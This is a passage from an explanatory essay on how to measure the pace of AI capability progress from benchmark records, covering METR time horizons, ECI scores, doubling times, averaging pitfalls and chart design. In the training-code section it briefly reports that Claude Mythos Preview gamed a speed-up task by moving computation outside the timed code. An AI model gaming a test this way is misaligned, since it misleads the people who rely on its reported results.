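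GPT-5.2 had probably already ended the interval in December, since Lee describes it as the leader before Claude Opus 4.6. The reader on 1 February was therefore probably counting days after a new record had been set but before anyone had published it. A safer rule is to stop the count when the first strong model without a published result is released. That rule would have stopped the count in December, after at most 37 days.

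A test's upper limit can also hide when a jump happened. METR's log for its time horizon page shows no new models between 8 May and 2 September 2026, but the record may have risen during that gap, because the suite has a 16-hour limit and can't register a higher record. We therefore can't use the gap to work out how long the wait for a higher record was.

### Why a random day tends to fall in a long interval

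The three finished intervals in the example series average 91 days. But if someone picks a day at random from the 273 days they cover, the interval containing that day will be about 100 days long on average.

A longer interval contains more days, so a random day is more likely to land in it. The chance of landing in the 113-day interval is 113/273, or 41%, compared with 19% for the 51-day interval. Weighting each interval's length by its chance gives:

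(51 × 51 + 113 × 113 + 109 × 109) / 273 = 27,251 / 273 = 99.8 days

Statisticians call this length bias, or the inspection paradox. In general:

average interval containing a random day = mean interval + variance of the intervals / mean interval

The variance here is about 803, so the second term is 803/91, or 8.8 days. If every interval were the same length, the variance would be zero and the two averages would be equal. The difference grows as the intervals become more uneven. On METR's old suite, the record stood for 104 days after GPT-5 and then for 5 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Those two intervals average 54.5 days, but the interval containing a randomly chosen day averages 99.5 days.

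Both averages are correct. Records last 91 days on average, but the record standing on a randomly chosen day lasts 100 days on average. Someone who estimates how long records last by looking at whichever one is current will get the second figure and may mistake it for the first.

The same effect makes long waits less surprising than they seem. In the example series, the current record had already stood for at least 69 days on 84 of the 273 days (31%). A wait that long may therefore not be a sign of a slowdown, even if it feels like one to someone expecting a record every 91 days.

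### One laboratory or the whole industry

The length of an interval also depends on whose records are in the series. Suppose two laboratories each double their time horizon, measured in minutes, every 120 days, but release models 60 days apart.

| Day | Laboratory A's record | Laboratory B's record | Industry record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 85 | 85 |
| 120 | 120 | 85 | 120 |
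| 180 | 120 | 170 | 170 |
| 240 | 240 | 170 | 240 |

Each laboratory's record doubles every 120 days. The industry record rises by a factor of 1.41, or half a doubling, every 60 days. Pooling the laboratories halves both the intervals between records and the log size of each jump, so the horizon still doubles every 120 days. Someone who counted records would find twice as many in the industry series as in either laboratory's, and someone who looked only at the multipliers would think the industry was progressing more slowly than either laboratory.

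If laboratory B were slightly weaker and scored 55 and 110 minutes on days 60 and 180, neither score would set an industry record. If its next model then caught up and reached 339 minutes on day 300, B's own record would have risen by a factor of 3.1 in 120 days, and B would seem to have accelerated sharply. But the industry record would have risen from 240 to 339 minutes in 60 days, which is exactly the old pace.

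METR's speed multiplier of 1.9 compares Anthropic's recent models with its earlier ones. According to Globaia's summary of METR's report, adding other laboratories' models lowers the estimate. Some of the acceleration may therefore reflect Anthropic gaining on its competitors rather than the whole industry speeding up.

Claude Opus 4 is a similar case in the example series. Its horizon was 68% longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which is a large jump in Anthropic's own series, but the jump doesn't appear in the industry series because Opus 4 came out after o3 and didn't beat it. A jump can also appear in the industry series without appearing in any one company's series, when a different company takes the lead. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within two months of GPT-5.2 and had twice its horizon, but because the models came from different companies, this doesn't show that either company doubled its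 own horizon in that time.

The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists a date and an organisation for each model, so anyone can build both kinds of series from it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI score of 154, four points above GPT-5. A series made up only of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would leave out that gain.

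## Combining multipliers and interval lengths into one rate

Each jump in the example series gives its own doubling time: 50 days for o3, 137 for GPT-5 and 188 for Claude Opus 4.5. To combine them, add up the log sizes and divide by the total elapsed time:

growth rate = sum of log sizes / sum of intervals

The log sizes add up to 2.415 doublings and the intervals to 273 days. The growth rate is therefore 0.00885 doublings a day, and the doubling time is 273 / 2.415, or 113 days. A year contains 365/113 = 3.23 doublings, so the yearly multiplier is 2^3.23, or about 9.4.

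The rule follows from asking which steady rate would have taken the record from 60 to 320 minutes in the same time. If the horizon grows by g doublings a day, then:

60 × 2^(273g) = 320, so g = log₂(320/60) / 273

The intermediate records have dropped out. They cancel because each one is the top of one multiplier and the bottom of the next:

(121/60) × (214/121) × (320/214) = 320/60 = 5.33

Leaving out an intermediate record therefore does not change the combined rate. Without o3, the series has a jump of 3.57 after 164 days and another of 1.50 after 109 days, and these still combine to 5.33 over 273 days. Other models probably set records between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but their omission does not affect the rate either. Errors in the intermediate records also cancel, but errors in the first and last do not.

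Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, 90 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's January table lists 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Anthropic's figure, the horizon doubled 4.5 times in the first year and 3 times in the second. With METR's, it doubled 3.9 times in the first year and 3.6 times in the second. Either way, the total is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months.

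The same rule works for the ECI, using points instead of log sizes. GPT-5 scored 150, and Gemini 3 Pro, released 103 days later, scored 154. The gain works out to about 14 points a year.

### Averages that give the wrong answer

It is tempting to average the three jumps directly, but the result depends on what one averages.

| Method | Calculation | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
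| Total log size over total time | 2.415 / 273 | 113 days | 9.4× |
| Mean of the growth rates | (0.0198 + 0.0073 + 0.0053) / 3 | 92 days | 15× |
| Mean of the doubling times | (50 + 137 + 188) / 3 | 125 days | 7.5× |
| Mean multiplier | (2.02 + 1.77 + 1.50) / 3 = 1.76 | – | – |

The mean of the growth rates is too high because it counts each interval equally, however long it lasted. The fast growth before o3 took up 51 of the 273 days, or 19%, but has a third of the weight. Weighting each rate by its duration restores the right answer:

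(51 × 0.0198 + 113 × 0.0073 + 109 × 0.0053) / 273 = 0.00885

Each product in the brackets is a rate multiplied by a time, which equals the log size, so this is the original rule in another form.

Doubling times need different weights because they measure days per doubling. Each should be weighted by the number of doublings it covers, so o3's 50 days gets a weight of 1.01 and Claude Opus 4.5's 188 days gets 0.58. The weighted average is again 113 days. A plain mean would give the slow last jump too much influence.

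The mean multiplier contains no information about time, and would be 1.76 whether the jumps came a week apart or two years apart. It also overstates the typical jump, since three jumps of 1.76 would multiply to 5.45 instead of the actual 5.33. The geometric mean, here the cube root of 5.33, gives the correct 1.75. The gap is much larger when the jumps are more uneven. Jumps of 1.1 and 6 have a mean of 3.55, but two jumps of 3.55 would multiply to 12.6, almost twice the true total of 6.6.

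Short intervals distort an average of rates the most. On METR's old suite, the doubling time was 319 days for the jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 7 days for the next jump to Claude Opus 4.5, and 102 days for the whole rise from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. Averaging the two growth rates gives a doubling time of 13 days, and averaging the two doubling times gives 163. If METR had never tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, every method would have given 102.

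Investors face the same problem with compound returns. A fund that doubles in its first year and gains nothing in its second has an average return of 50% a year, but two years of 50% growth would multiply the money by 2.25. The compound rate that doubles it in two years is 41%. Fund managers can also make a good week look spectacular by annualising it. Annualising the five-day jump to Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite would give 54 doublings in a year.

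### The renewal-reward theorem

Dividing total growth by total time gives the average rate over the past. Using that rate to estimate the long-run pace requires an assumption about how jumps and intervals arise, and probability theory has a standard result for this kind of estimate.

A renewal process is a series of events separated by random intervals that all come from the same distribution. If each event also brings a random amount of something, called a reward, the long-run reward per unit of time is the mean reward divided by the mean interval. Vlasiou (2014), in *Renewal Processes with Costs and Rewards*, reviews this theorem and gives a short proof. For capability records, the reward is the log size of a jump:

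long-run growth rate = mean log size / mean interval

In the example series, that is 0.805 doublings over 91 days, or 0.00885 a day again.

The proof splits the growth per day into two factors:

total growth / days = (total growth / number of jumps) × (number of jumps / days)

As the number of jumps grows, the first factor approaches the mean log size and the second approaches one divided by the mean interval. Neither limit involves the mean of the individual ratios.

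The theorem allows the reward to depend on the length of its interval, as in Vlasiou's example of a taxi fare that depends on the length of the trip. Suppose a driver alternates between five-minute trips for $10 and hour-long trips for $40, with no waiting in between. Averaging the two hourly rates, $120 and $40, gives $80. But the driver makes $50 every 65 minutes, or about $46 an hour. AI records could follow a similar pattern if longer waits bring larger jumps. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) found something similar across 25 technologies, where those with long average waits tended to improve in large steps.

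If longer waits tend to end in larger jumps, the next jump after a random day will tend to be larger than average, because a random day is more likely to fall in a long interval. *Lecture-12*, from the Indian Institute of Science, proves this for rewards that build up over the interval. In the example series, the largest jump followed the shortest wait, so the next jump after a random day averages 0.76 doublings, slightly less than the plain mean of 0.81.

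The theorem requires each pair of jump and interval to come from the same distribution, independently of the other pairs, which is a strong assumption for AI. If developers have started to release better models more often, the ratio averages a slow period with a fast one and may not match the current pace. The theorem also describes the long run, and three jumps are far too few for the averages to settle.

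### Where to start and stop

A record moves only on certain days, so shifting a window by a day or two can change its growth completely.

| Window in 2025 | Length | Record at start and end | Jumps inside | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April to 8 August | 115 days | 60 and 214 minutes | 2 | 63 days |
| 17 April to 6 August | 111 days | 121 and 121 minutes | 0 | No growth |

Both windows cover nearly the same period, the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5, but the shorter one leaves out the jumps at both ends, which the longer one includes.

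A forecaster can avoid this by counting as many jumps as intervals. The simplest way is to measure from the day of one record to the day of a later record, leaving out the jump that set the first and including the jump that set the later record. From 16 April to 7 August, this gives one jump of 1.77 and one interval of 113 days, for a doubling time of 137 days.

One could also count the jump at the start instead of the one at the end. That would pair o3's multiplier of 2.02 with the same 113 days and give a doubling time of 112 days. The choice hardly matters in a long series, and the renewal-reward theorem holds either way. In a short series, it makes more sense to pair each jump with the interval before it, since much of the progress measured in a new model probably happened during that interval.

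The counting rule prevents the worst errors but does not specify which records to start and finish with. The doubling time is 89 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, but 158 days from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's three horizons show the same problem over a longer period. They imply a doubling every 3.1 months, although the article gives a figure of roughly four. Starting from Claude Opus 3 makes growth look faster, because GPT-4 had already reached about four minutes a year earlier. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 adds a year with almost no growth and raises the doubling time to 4.7 months.

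Claude Opus 4.5's record had stood for 69 days by 1 February 2026. Including that wait gives 2.415 doublings in 342 days, a doubling time of 142 days instead of 113. If records arrive at regular intervals, 142 days is too long, because it counts part of a wait but not the jump that will end it. If a new record is equally likely every day, including the wait gives the right growth rate on average. Stopping at the third jump, which gives the 113-day figure, would then overstate the rate by half on average, because a run of short intervals raises the calculated rate more than a run of long ones lowers it. Giving both figures is useful when a record has stood for a long time.

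### Endpoints or a fitted line

METR finds its doubling times by using least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the record-setting horizons against their release dates. For the example series, this gives a doubling time of 120 days, compared with 113 days using only the first and last points.

Both figures are weighted averages of the same three growth rates.

| Interval ending with | Growth rate (doublings a day) | Weight from endpoints | Weight from regression |
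|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.0198 | 19% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0073 | 41% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0053 | 40% | 37% |

The endpoint method weights each interval by its length. Regression gives extra weight to intervals in the middle of the series, because more pairs of earlier and later points span them.

The better method depends on why the points stray from the line. If the true horizon grows steadily and each measurement has its own independent error, regression does better because the errors partly average out. Its standard error is only about 9% smaller than the endpoint method's with the four dates in the example series, but about half as large with 20 evenly spaced records.

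Now suppose the measurements are exact but progress is uneven. A lucky breakthrough raises the current record and every later one, because later models build on it. Regression counts each later point as new evidence of fast growth, though they all reflect the same breakthrough. The endpoint method counts the breakthrough once, and in a long series of this kind, the regression estimate has about 20% higher variance than the endpoint estimate. The usual standard error from regression software would also be much too small.

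Capability records contain both measurement errors and lasting surprises. Because the errors on individual horizons are so large, regression is a reasonable choice for a series of a dozen or more models, provided its error bars allow for lasting surprises. It helps little with three or four records. If Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon were 20% shorter than measured, the estimated doubling time would rise by about 15% under either method, from 113 to 130 days using the endpoints and from 120 to 138 days using regression.

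Intermediate records also don't cancel in a regression, so leaving out o3 changes its estimate from 120 days to 111. A burst of minor records can pull the line towards the period when they occurred. If the pace changed partway through, the fitted slope may describe a rate that never held. It takes little work to calculate the rate both with and without regression, and a large gap between the two results suggests uneven growth or an unusual record at one end.

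### METR's three doubling times

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for Time Horizon 1.1, each from a regression with a different starting date.

| Models released since | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly multiplier on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

All three fits end with the same models, so they differ because later starting dates leave out more of the early years, when growth was slower.

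Including 2023 has a particularly strong effect on the estimated doubling time. METR puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and the November version at 3.6. The endpoint doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5 is 151 days from the March version but 116 days from the November version, because the later start removes 237 days and almost no growth. A fit that starts in 2024 omits this flat period.

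Growth in 2024 also explains why the since-2024 fit has a shorter doubling time than the example series, which starts in February 2025 and doubles every 113 days. On the new suite, the horizon grew from about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every 80 days.

Part of the difference between the suites comes from the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Lower estimates at the start and higher ones at the end made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any change in the models. METR's 95% intervals for the two doubling times, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap.

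The agreement on 196 days is less impressive than it looks because both fits use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't retest on the new tasks. These are the earliest points, and points far from the middle of a regression have the most influence on its slope.

Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility of faster growth from 2024 in their original paper. But Joel Becker of METR warns in *Straight lines on graphs* that about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably distinguish a real change in trend from noise around the old one, although luck becomes a less plausible explanation as more results come in. Poleg quotes later METR doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, which are close to the January figures and come from a file with observations up to April 2026.

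Anyone quoting one of these doubling times should say what date it starts from and why. "The first year with several comparable models" is a better reason than "the point where the curve gets steeper", because picking the steepest stretch guarantees a fast rate.

### Anthropic's training-code series

When Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has results for two models in between.

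| Model | Release | Speed-up | Interval | Multiplier | Log size | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | about 3× | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 16.5× | 186 days | 5.5 | 2.46 | 76 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 34× | 73 days | 2.06 | 1.04 | 70 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 51.9× | 61 days | 1.53 | 0.61 | 100 days |

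The growth rates are much more alike than the multipliers, which fall from 5.5 to 1.53 partly because the intervals became shorter. Overall, the speed-up rose by a factor of 17.3 in 320 days, which is 4.11 doublings, or one every 78 days.

The speed-ups depend on the starting code. If Anthropic had begun with code that ran half as fast, a model that produced the same final code would have had twice the speed-up. The multipliers between models wouldn't have changed, because the starting speed cancels. Anthropic itself warns against reading the 52× as a real-world training speed-up and recommends comparisons on the same task. One such comparison is with a skilled human, who would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

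The last record deserves particular scrutiny because the overall rate depends on it. Mythos Preview cheated in some attempts by moving the computation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded the invalid attempts and had people check the top scores. It also reran Claude Opus 4.6 after finding a bug that had limited how much text the model could process, but any error in that model's score would affect only how the total gain is divided between the last two jumps.

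A wrong date at either end of the interval distorts the rate as much as a wrong score does. According to traeai, a site that collects AI news, Anthropic corrected a statement that dated Claude Opus 4's result to May 2024 instead of May 2025. The wrong date would have added a year to the interval and made the doubling time 167 days.

The 78-day doubling time also applies only to this task. In a similar exercise in the system card, models speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. The best speed-up rose from 252× for Claude Opus 4.5 to 399× for Mythos Preview, which is a doubling time of 202 days, compared with 81 days for the same two models on the training code.

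### What to report

A doubling time alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A few more figures let a reader check the calculation and see whether one jump dominates.

| Figure | Time horizon | Training code |
|---|---|---|
| First and last record | 60 and 320 minutes | About 3× and 51.9× |
| Total multiplier | 5.33 | 17.3 |
| Elapsed time | 273 days | 320 days |
| Number of jumps | 3 | 3 |
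| Largest jump's share of log growth | 42% (o3) | 60% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Share of time before that jump | 19% | 58% |
| Doubling time | 113 days | 78 days |
| Uncertainty | 81 to 189 days | 73 to 82 days, from rounding alone |

The largest jump's share of the growth is hard to interpret without knowing how much time preceded it. The jump to Claude Opus 4.5 accounts for 60% of the growth in the training-code series, but the interval before it made up 58% of the elapsed time, so the jump was about as large as steady growth would have produced. The jump to o3 accounts for 42% of the growth, but the interval before it made up only 19% of the time, and the estimated rate depends heavily on whether the series includes that jump.

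The range for the time horizon comes from METR's confidence intervals for the first and last models, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. If the errors were independent, the range would widen to between 72 and 259 days. Neither range accounts for uneven progress. The range for the training code covers only readings of "about 3×" from 2.5× to 3.5×, so the true uncertainty is larger.

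## How monthly charts distort jumps

A capability record changes only on release days, but organisations usually report figures monthly or quarterly. Plotted monthly, the example series has six flat months and three months of very fast growth.

| Month in 2025 | Record at month end (minutes) | Multiplier on the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| March | 60 | 1.00 |
| April | 121 | 2.02 |
| May | 121 | 1.00 |
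| June | 121 | 1.00 |
| July | 121 | 1.00 |
| August | 214 | 1.77 |
| September | 214 | 1.00 |
| October | 214 | 1.00 |
| November | 320 | 1.50 |

This chart has only three new records in nine months, so at least six of the months had to be flat, however steadily developers were working. Someone looking at it at the end of July would have seen three flat months in a row and could easily have thought progress had stalled. A month later, the 77% rise would have looked like a surge.

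Annualising a single month's growth makes this worse. If the record had grown every month as it did in April, it would have risen about 4,500-fold in a year, from 121 minutes to some 9,100 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Annualising May's growth instead gives no increase. Claude Opus 4.6 actually reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

The arithmetic mean of the nine multipliers doesn't solve the problem, because nine months of growth at that mean, 1.253, would multiply the record by 7.6 instead of the true 5.33. The geometric mean, 1.204, gives the right total. It depends only on the first and last records, so the choice of grid doesn't affect it as long as the grid captures both.

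### Shifting the grid

The results of quarterly reporting depend on when the quarters begin, so it isn't an easy fix, even though the example series has about one jump per quarter.

| Quarters ending in | First multiplier | Second | Third | Apparent story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, September, December | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.50 | A smooth slowdown |
| July, October, January | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.50 | A standstill, then a surge |
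| Mid-August, mid-November, mid-February | 1.77 | 1.00 | 1.50 | A stall in the autumn |

The data are identical in all three rows. In the second and third rows, o3's jump falls in the quarter before the first one shown. (The last column of multipliers holds only for the four-model series, because other strong models came out between December and February.)

The second row has a flat quarter because 113 days passed between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, and a quarter lasts about 91. A whole quarter fits between the two releases if it begins within about three weeks after o3's. The quarter from May to July does, but the one from April to June includes o3's release.

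A simple rule covers cases like this. Suppose two successive jumps are L days apart, each reporting period lasts w days, and the grid starts on a random day:

- if L is less than w, both jumps fall in the same period with probability 1 − L/w
- if L is between w and 2w, there is an empty period between them with probability L/w − 1

The chance of an empty quarter is 24% between o3 and GPT-5 and 19% between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. No quarterly grid can have both empty quarters, because those two quarters and GPT-5's quarter between them would take about 274 days, and only 222 days separate o3 from Claude Opus 4.5. The two chances therefore add up, and 43% of possible quarterly grids show a quarter without progress between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

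The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. By the rule above, a gap of exactly seven weeks between lead changes contains at least one whole calendar month about 61% of the time, so a flat month on the ECI is weak evidence of a slowdown.

### Jumps near a boundary

Short intervals cause the opposite problem. On a monthly chart of METR's old suite, the jumps that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 made five days apart merge into a single 2.09-fold jump in November. If both models had come out eight days later, the chart would show a 1.25-fold jump in November and a 1.67-fold jump in December, which would look like accelerating growth.

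Which jumps merge can also depend on the date used for each model. By the dates in METR's log, those two jumps fall in separate months, because METR added the second model on 19 December. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 fall in the same month, because METR added both in April.

Even a daily chart can merge jumps. Epoch AI lists both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex with a release date of 5 February 2026, and gives them ECI scores of 155.6 and 155.9. Both beat GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December and scored 154.7. A daily chart shows one jump of 1.1 points from GPT-5.2 Pro, but an hourly chart might show two smaller ones.

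In the same data, o3 has a release date of 16 April 2025 and a publication date of 20 December 2024. Plotting by publication date would move o3 four months earlier, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would then never have held the record. The April date is right for o3's score because Epoch AI tested the version released then. The two dates for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus are 31 March and 1 April 2026, so the choice between them changes both its month and its quarter.

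Months also vary in length. If the horizon doubled smoothly every 113 days, it would grow by 18.7% in a 28-day February and 20.9% in March. Compounded over twelve months, those rates give 7.9-fold and 9.8-fold growth a year, although the pace never changed. Dividing each log change by the number of days in the month removes this error but not the others.

### Filling the gaps between records

A month-end chart carries each record forward until the next one replaces it. Some charts instead average the daily record over each month, and others draw a straight line from one record to the next. The multipliers below come from the same four horizons, with the straight lines drawn on a logarithmic scale.

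| Month in 2025 | Month-end record | Monthly average | Interpolated month-end value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| April | 2.02 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| May | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| June | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| July | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| August | 1.77 | 1.62 | 1.13 |
| September | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| October | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| November | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

Carry-forward accurately shows the public record, which stays flat between releases, but it is misleading about what developers can do in private because it assigns all the growth to the month of release.

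Monthly averages split a jump across two months, in proportions that depend on when in the month it happens. A jump raises only the daily values from its date onward, so a jump on the last day of a 30-day month raises just one of the 30 values in that month's average. o3 came out halfway through April, so its doubling appears as a rise of 51% in April and 34% in May. Claude Opus 4.5 came out near the end of November, so most of its jump would appear in December. San José State University describes the same uneven weighting in temperature averages and recommends instead using the value at a fixed point in each period, such as the end or midpoint.

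Interpolation assumes that ability grew at a constant rate between records. This is sometimes a reasonable guess about private progress, but it relies on hindsight. Nobody could have drawn the line through May, June and July until GPT-5's result appeared in August. The interpolated value for July therefore depends partly on GPT-5's score, and a forecasting method tested on such data would use information that no forecaster had at the time.

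The line's scale also affects the monthly growth rates. A straight line on a logarithmic scale gives growth of 16% or 17% in each of May, June and July. A straight line in minutes gives 19%, 16% and 14%, because the same number of added minutes is a smaller proportion of a larger horizon. A straight line in minutes therefore makes growth appear to slow during every long interval.

Interpolated series also have misleading statistical properties. Dezhbakhsh and Levy (1994), in *Periodic properties of interpolated time series*, studied what happens when economists draw straight lines between infrequent observations. The variance of the resulting series rises and falls in a regular cycle, peaking at the real observations. If the errors in two neighboring observations are independent and have equal variance, the error variance midway between them is half as large, so the chart looks most precise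 where there are no measurements.

Dezhbakhsh and Levy also found that interpolation makes neighbouring values look more closely related than they were. This can make a temporary departure from a steady trend seem to last longer. Earlier simulations found the opposite bias for a series that follows a random walk. An interpolated capability series is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a large jump put the record permanently ahead of its old trend.

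### Momentum that comes from averaging

Averaging can also make growth look as if it has momentum when each jump is independent of the last. Suppose records arrive at random, and one arrives when a fraction u of the month has passed. The average log record for that month includes 1 − u of the jump, and the next month's change includes the remaining u. If every date is equally likely:

average of u(1 − u) = 1/6

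average of (1 − u)² + u² = 2/3

The first average determines the covariance between successive monthly changes, and the second determines the variance of each change. Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation between successive changes, which is (1/6) / (2/3), or 0.25.

Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, established the general result for a random walk, a series whose changes are independent of one another. Franses (2019), in *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation*, gives the formula for averages of m readings:

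correlation = (m² − 1) / (2(2m² + 1))

The correlation between changes in neighbouring periods is 1/6 with two readings per period and 0.2496 with 30, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of readings grows. Changes further apart are uncorrelated, because a single jump can affect at most two successive changes.

*Stochastic Properties of Time-Averaged Financial Data* confirmed Working's predictions with S&P 500 data from 1957 to 2001. Ahmad and Paya (2020) also found correlations in exchange rates consistent with the theory.

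In a chart of monthly average records, an unusually good month will therefore tend to be followed by another. A correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation, and distinguishing it reliably from zero would take more than five years of monthly data. Someone with enough data could still mistake this effect of averaging for a feature of AI research. The 0.25 figure assumes that jumps arrive at random. If developers release models on a regular schedule, a jump makes another one soon afterwards less likely, which lowers the correlation. Monthly averages can still mislead in that case, since *The Granularity Paradox* cites earlier work showing that averaging loses more information in such series, where rises and falls tend to alternate.

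Changes between month-end values of a random walk have no such correlation, and month-end values are also better for forecasting. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2020) compared forecasting next month's average oil price from the latest month's average with forecasting it from that month's last daily price. In theory, if daily prices follow a random walk, using the last price reduces the mean squared error by 46%. The reduction falls to 12% three months ahead and about 1% two years ahead. In the oil price data, the reduction for the next month was 40%.

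The choice of benchmark also changed which forecasting models seemed to work. Benmoussa and colleagues found that several models beat the forecast from monthly averages, but only long-horizon forecasts based on futures prices beat the forecast from closing prices. The other models' apparent skill may have come largely from comparison with a weak benchmark. In later work, Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2026) added daily prices to the models, and some then beat the closing-price forecast at short horizons.

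The case against averages is even stronger for a capability record, because a record can't fall. The average for April 2025 was 90.5 minutes, but the record at the end of the month was 121, so a forecast of 90.5 for May was certain to be too low. Anyone who knew about o3 could also have calculated the 34% rise in May's average on 30 April. *Don't Ruin the Surprise* (Snudden, 2023) found the same problem in economics, where earlier daily data could predict more than 70% of the supposed shocks economists had estimated from averaged data.

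### Epoch AI's four versions of the data

In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI prepared each capability series in four ways to test whether its conclusions about acceleration depended on the method, and found that they did not. For the example series, fitting a straight line to the log horizons gives a slightly different doubling time with each method.

| Preparation | What counts as a data point | Points in the example | Doubling time |
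|---|---|---|---|
| SOTA on release | Each model that beats all earlier releases | 4 | 120 days |
| Named releases | Each main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | 5, with Claude Opus 4 | 118 days |
| Daily max | The record on every day, carried forward | 274 | 129 days |
| Daily interpolated | A value for every day, on straight lines between records | 274 | 129 days |

The series of named releases can fall because it can include models that set no record. It leaves out minor variants, which would add points but little information. The daily versions give longer doubling times because they put less weight on the short, fast interval before o3. With interpolation, that interval has 9% of the weight, compared with 14% in the fit to four points. Under daily max, the jump to Claude Opus 4.5 hardly affects the fit because it appears only on the last of the 274 days.

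The 270 extra points contain no new measurements, but ordinary regression software treats each one as independent evidence. As a result, the standard error falls from about 19% of the fitted growth rate for the four records to about 1.4% for the interpolated series, which is far too small. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which dividing a series into finer periods improves the fit to past data but makes forecasts worse. Epoch AI tested the stability of its daily results by removing whole blocks containing 10% of the data. This is a better test than removing single days, because the days next to a missing day contain nearly the same information.

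Epoch AI included interpolation because more frequent releases can make progress look faster under carry-forward. Suppose the horizon of the best model in existence doubles every 120 days, and developers release their best model every 120 days. The public record is then 0 to 120 days out of date, with an average of 60. If developers start releasing every 30 days, the average delay falls to 15 days. This adds 45 days of progress, or 0.375 doublings, to the public record even though research has not sped up.

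The average log record would rise by 2.375 doublings, instead of 2, between the 240 days before the switch and the 240 days after it, so progress would look 19% faster. In the next 240 days, the record would grow by 2 doublings again. Interpolation avoids this false speed-up here because the released models, however many there are, all lie on one straight line on a logarithmic scale.

This matters for real data because leads on the ECI have become much shorter. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023 and that no later model has led for much more than three months. Faster progress may explain some of the change, but so may more competitors and more frequent releases. A related problem is that a fit with one point per release gives more weight to periods with many releases, so Epoch AI also measured its forecasting errors on daily interpolated values.

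### Better ways to show the same data

The best chart for a capability record is a staircase with a logarithmic vertical axis and a step at each release date. The flat lines show how long each record stood, and the height of each step shows its multiplier. On a linear axis, the example series rises by 61, 93 and 106 minutes, which looks like acceleration even though the multipliers fall from 2.02 to 1.50. ECI scores need a linear axis because a given difference in points means the same thing anywhere on the scale.

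The chart should come with a table of the jumps, listing dates, scores and intervals. Readers can then calculate the rate over any period, weighting each interval by its length, and see when two records came only a few days apart. If the source revises its scores, the chart should use the revised values throughout. Otherwise a correction such as METR's in March 2026 could look like a fall in ability that month.

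Longer windows help because they contain more jumps, so gaining or losing one at either end matters less. Six months is still too short for the example series. The record rose by a factor of 3.57 in the six months to the end of August, 1.77 in the six months to October, and 2.64 in the six months to November. Measured in doublings, growth in the fastest window was more than twice that in the slowest.

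However, long windows and infrequent readings both make real changes harder to detect. Otero, Panagiotidis and Papapanagiotou (2021) simulated series with repeated bubbles and found that a test for explosive growth missed many more of the bubbles when it used less frequent observations. Keeping the exact dates and calculating growth over long windows is better than keeping only annual or quarterly values.

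Any claim based on a monthly or quarterly pattern should also hold when the periods start on different dates. OpenAI's ECI scores show why. Its best score was 154.7 at the start of 2026 and rose to 155.9 on 5 February, 157.9 on 5 March and 161.3 on 23 April.

| Month ending on | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last day, January to April | 0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| The 15th, February to May | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 3.4 |

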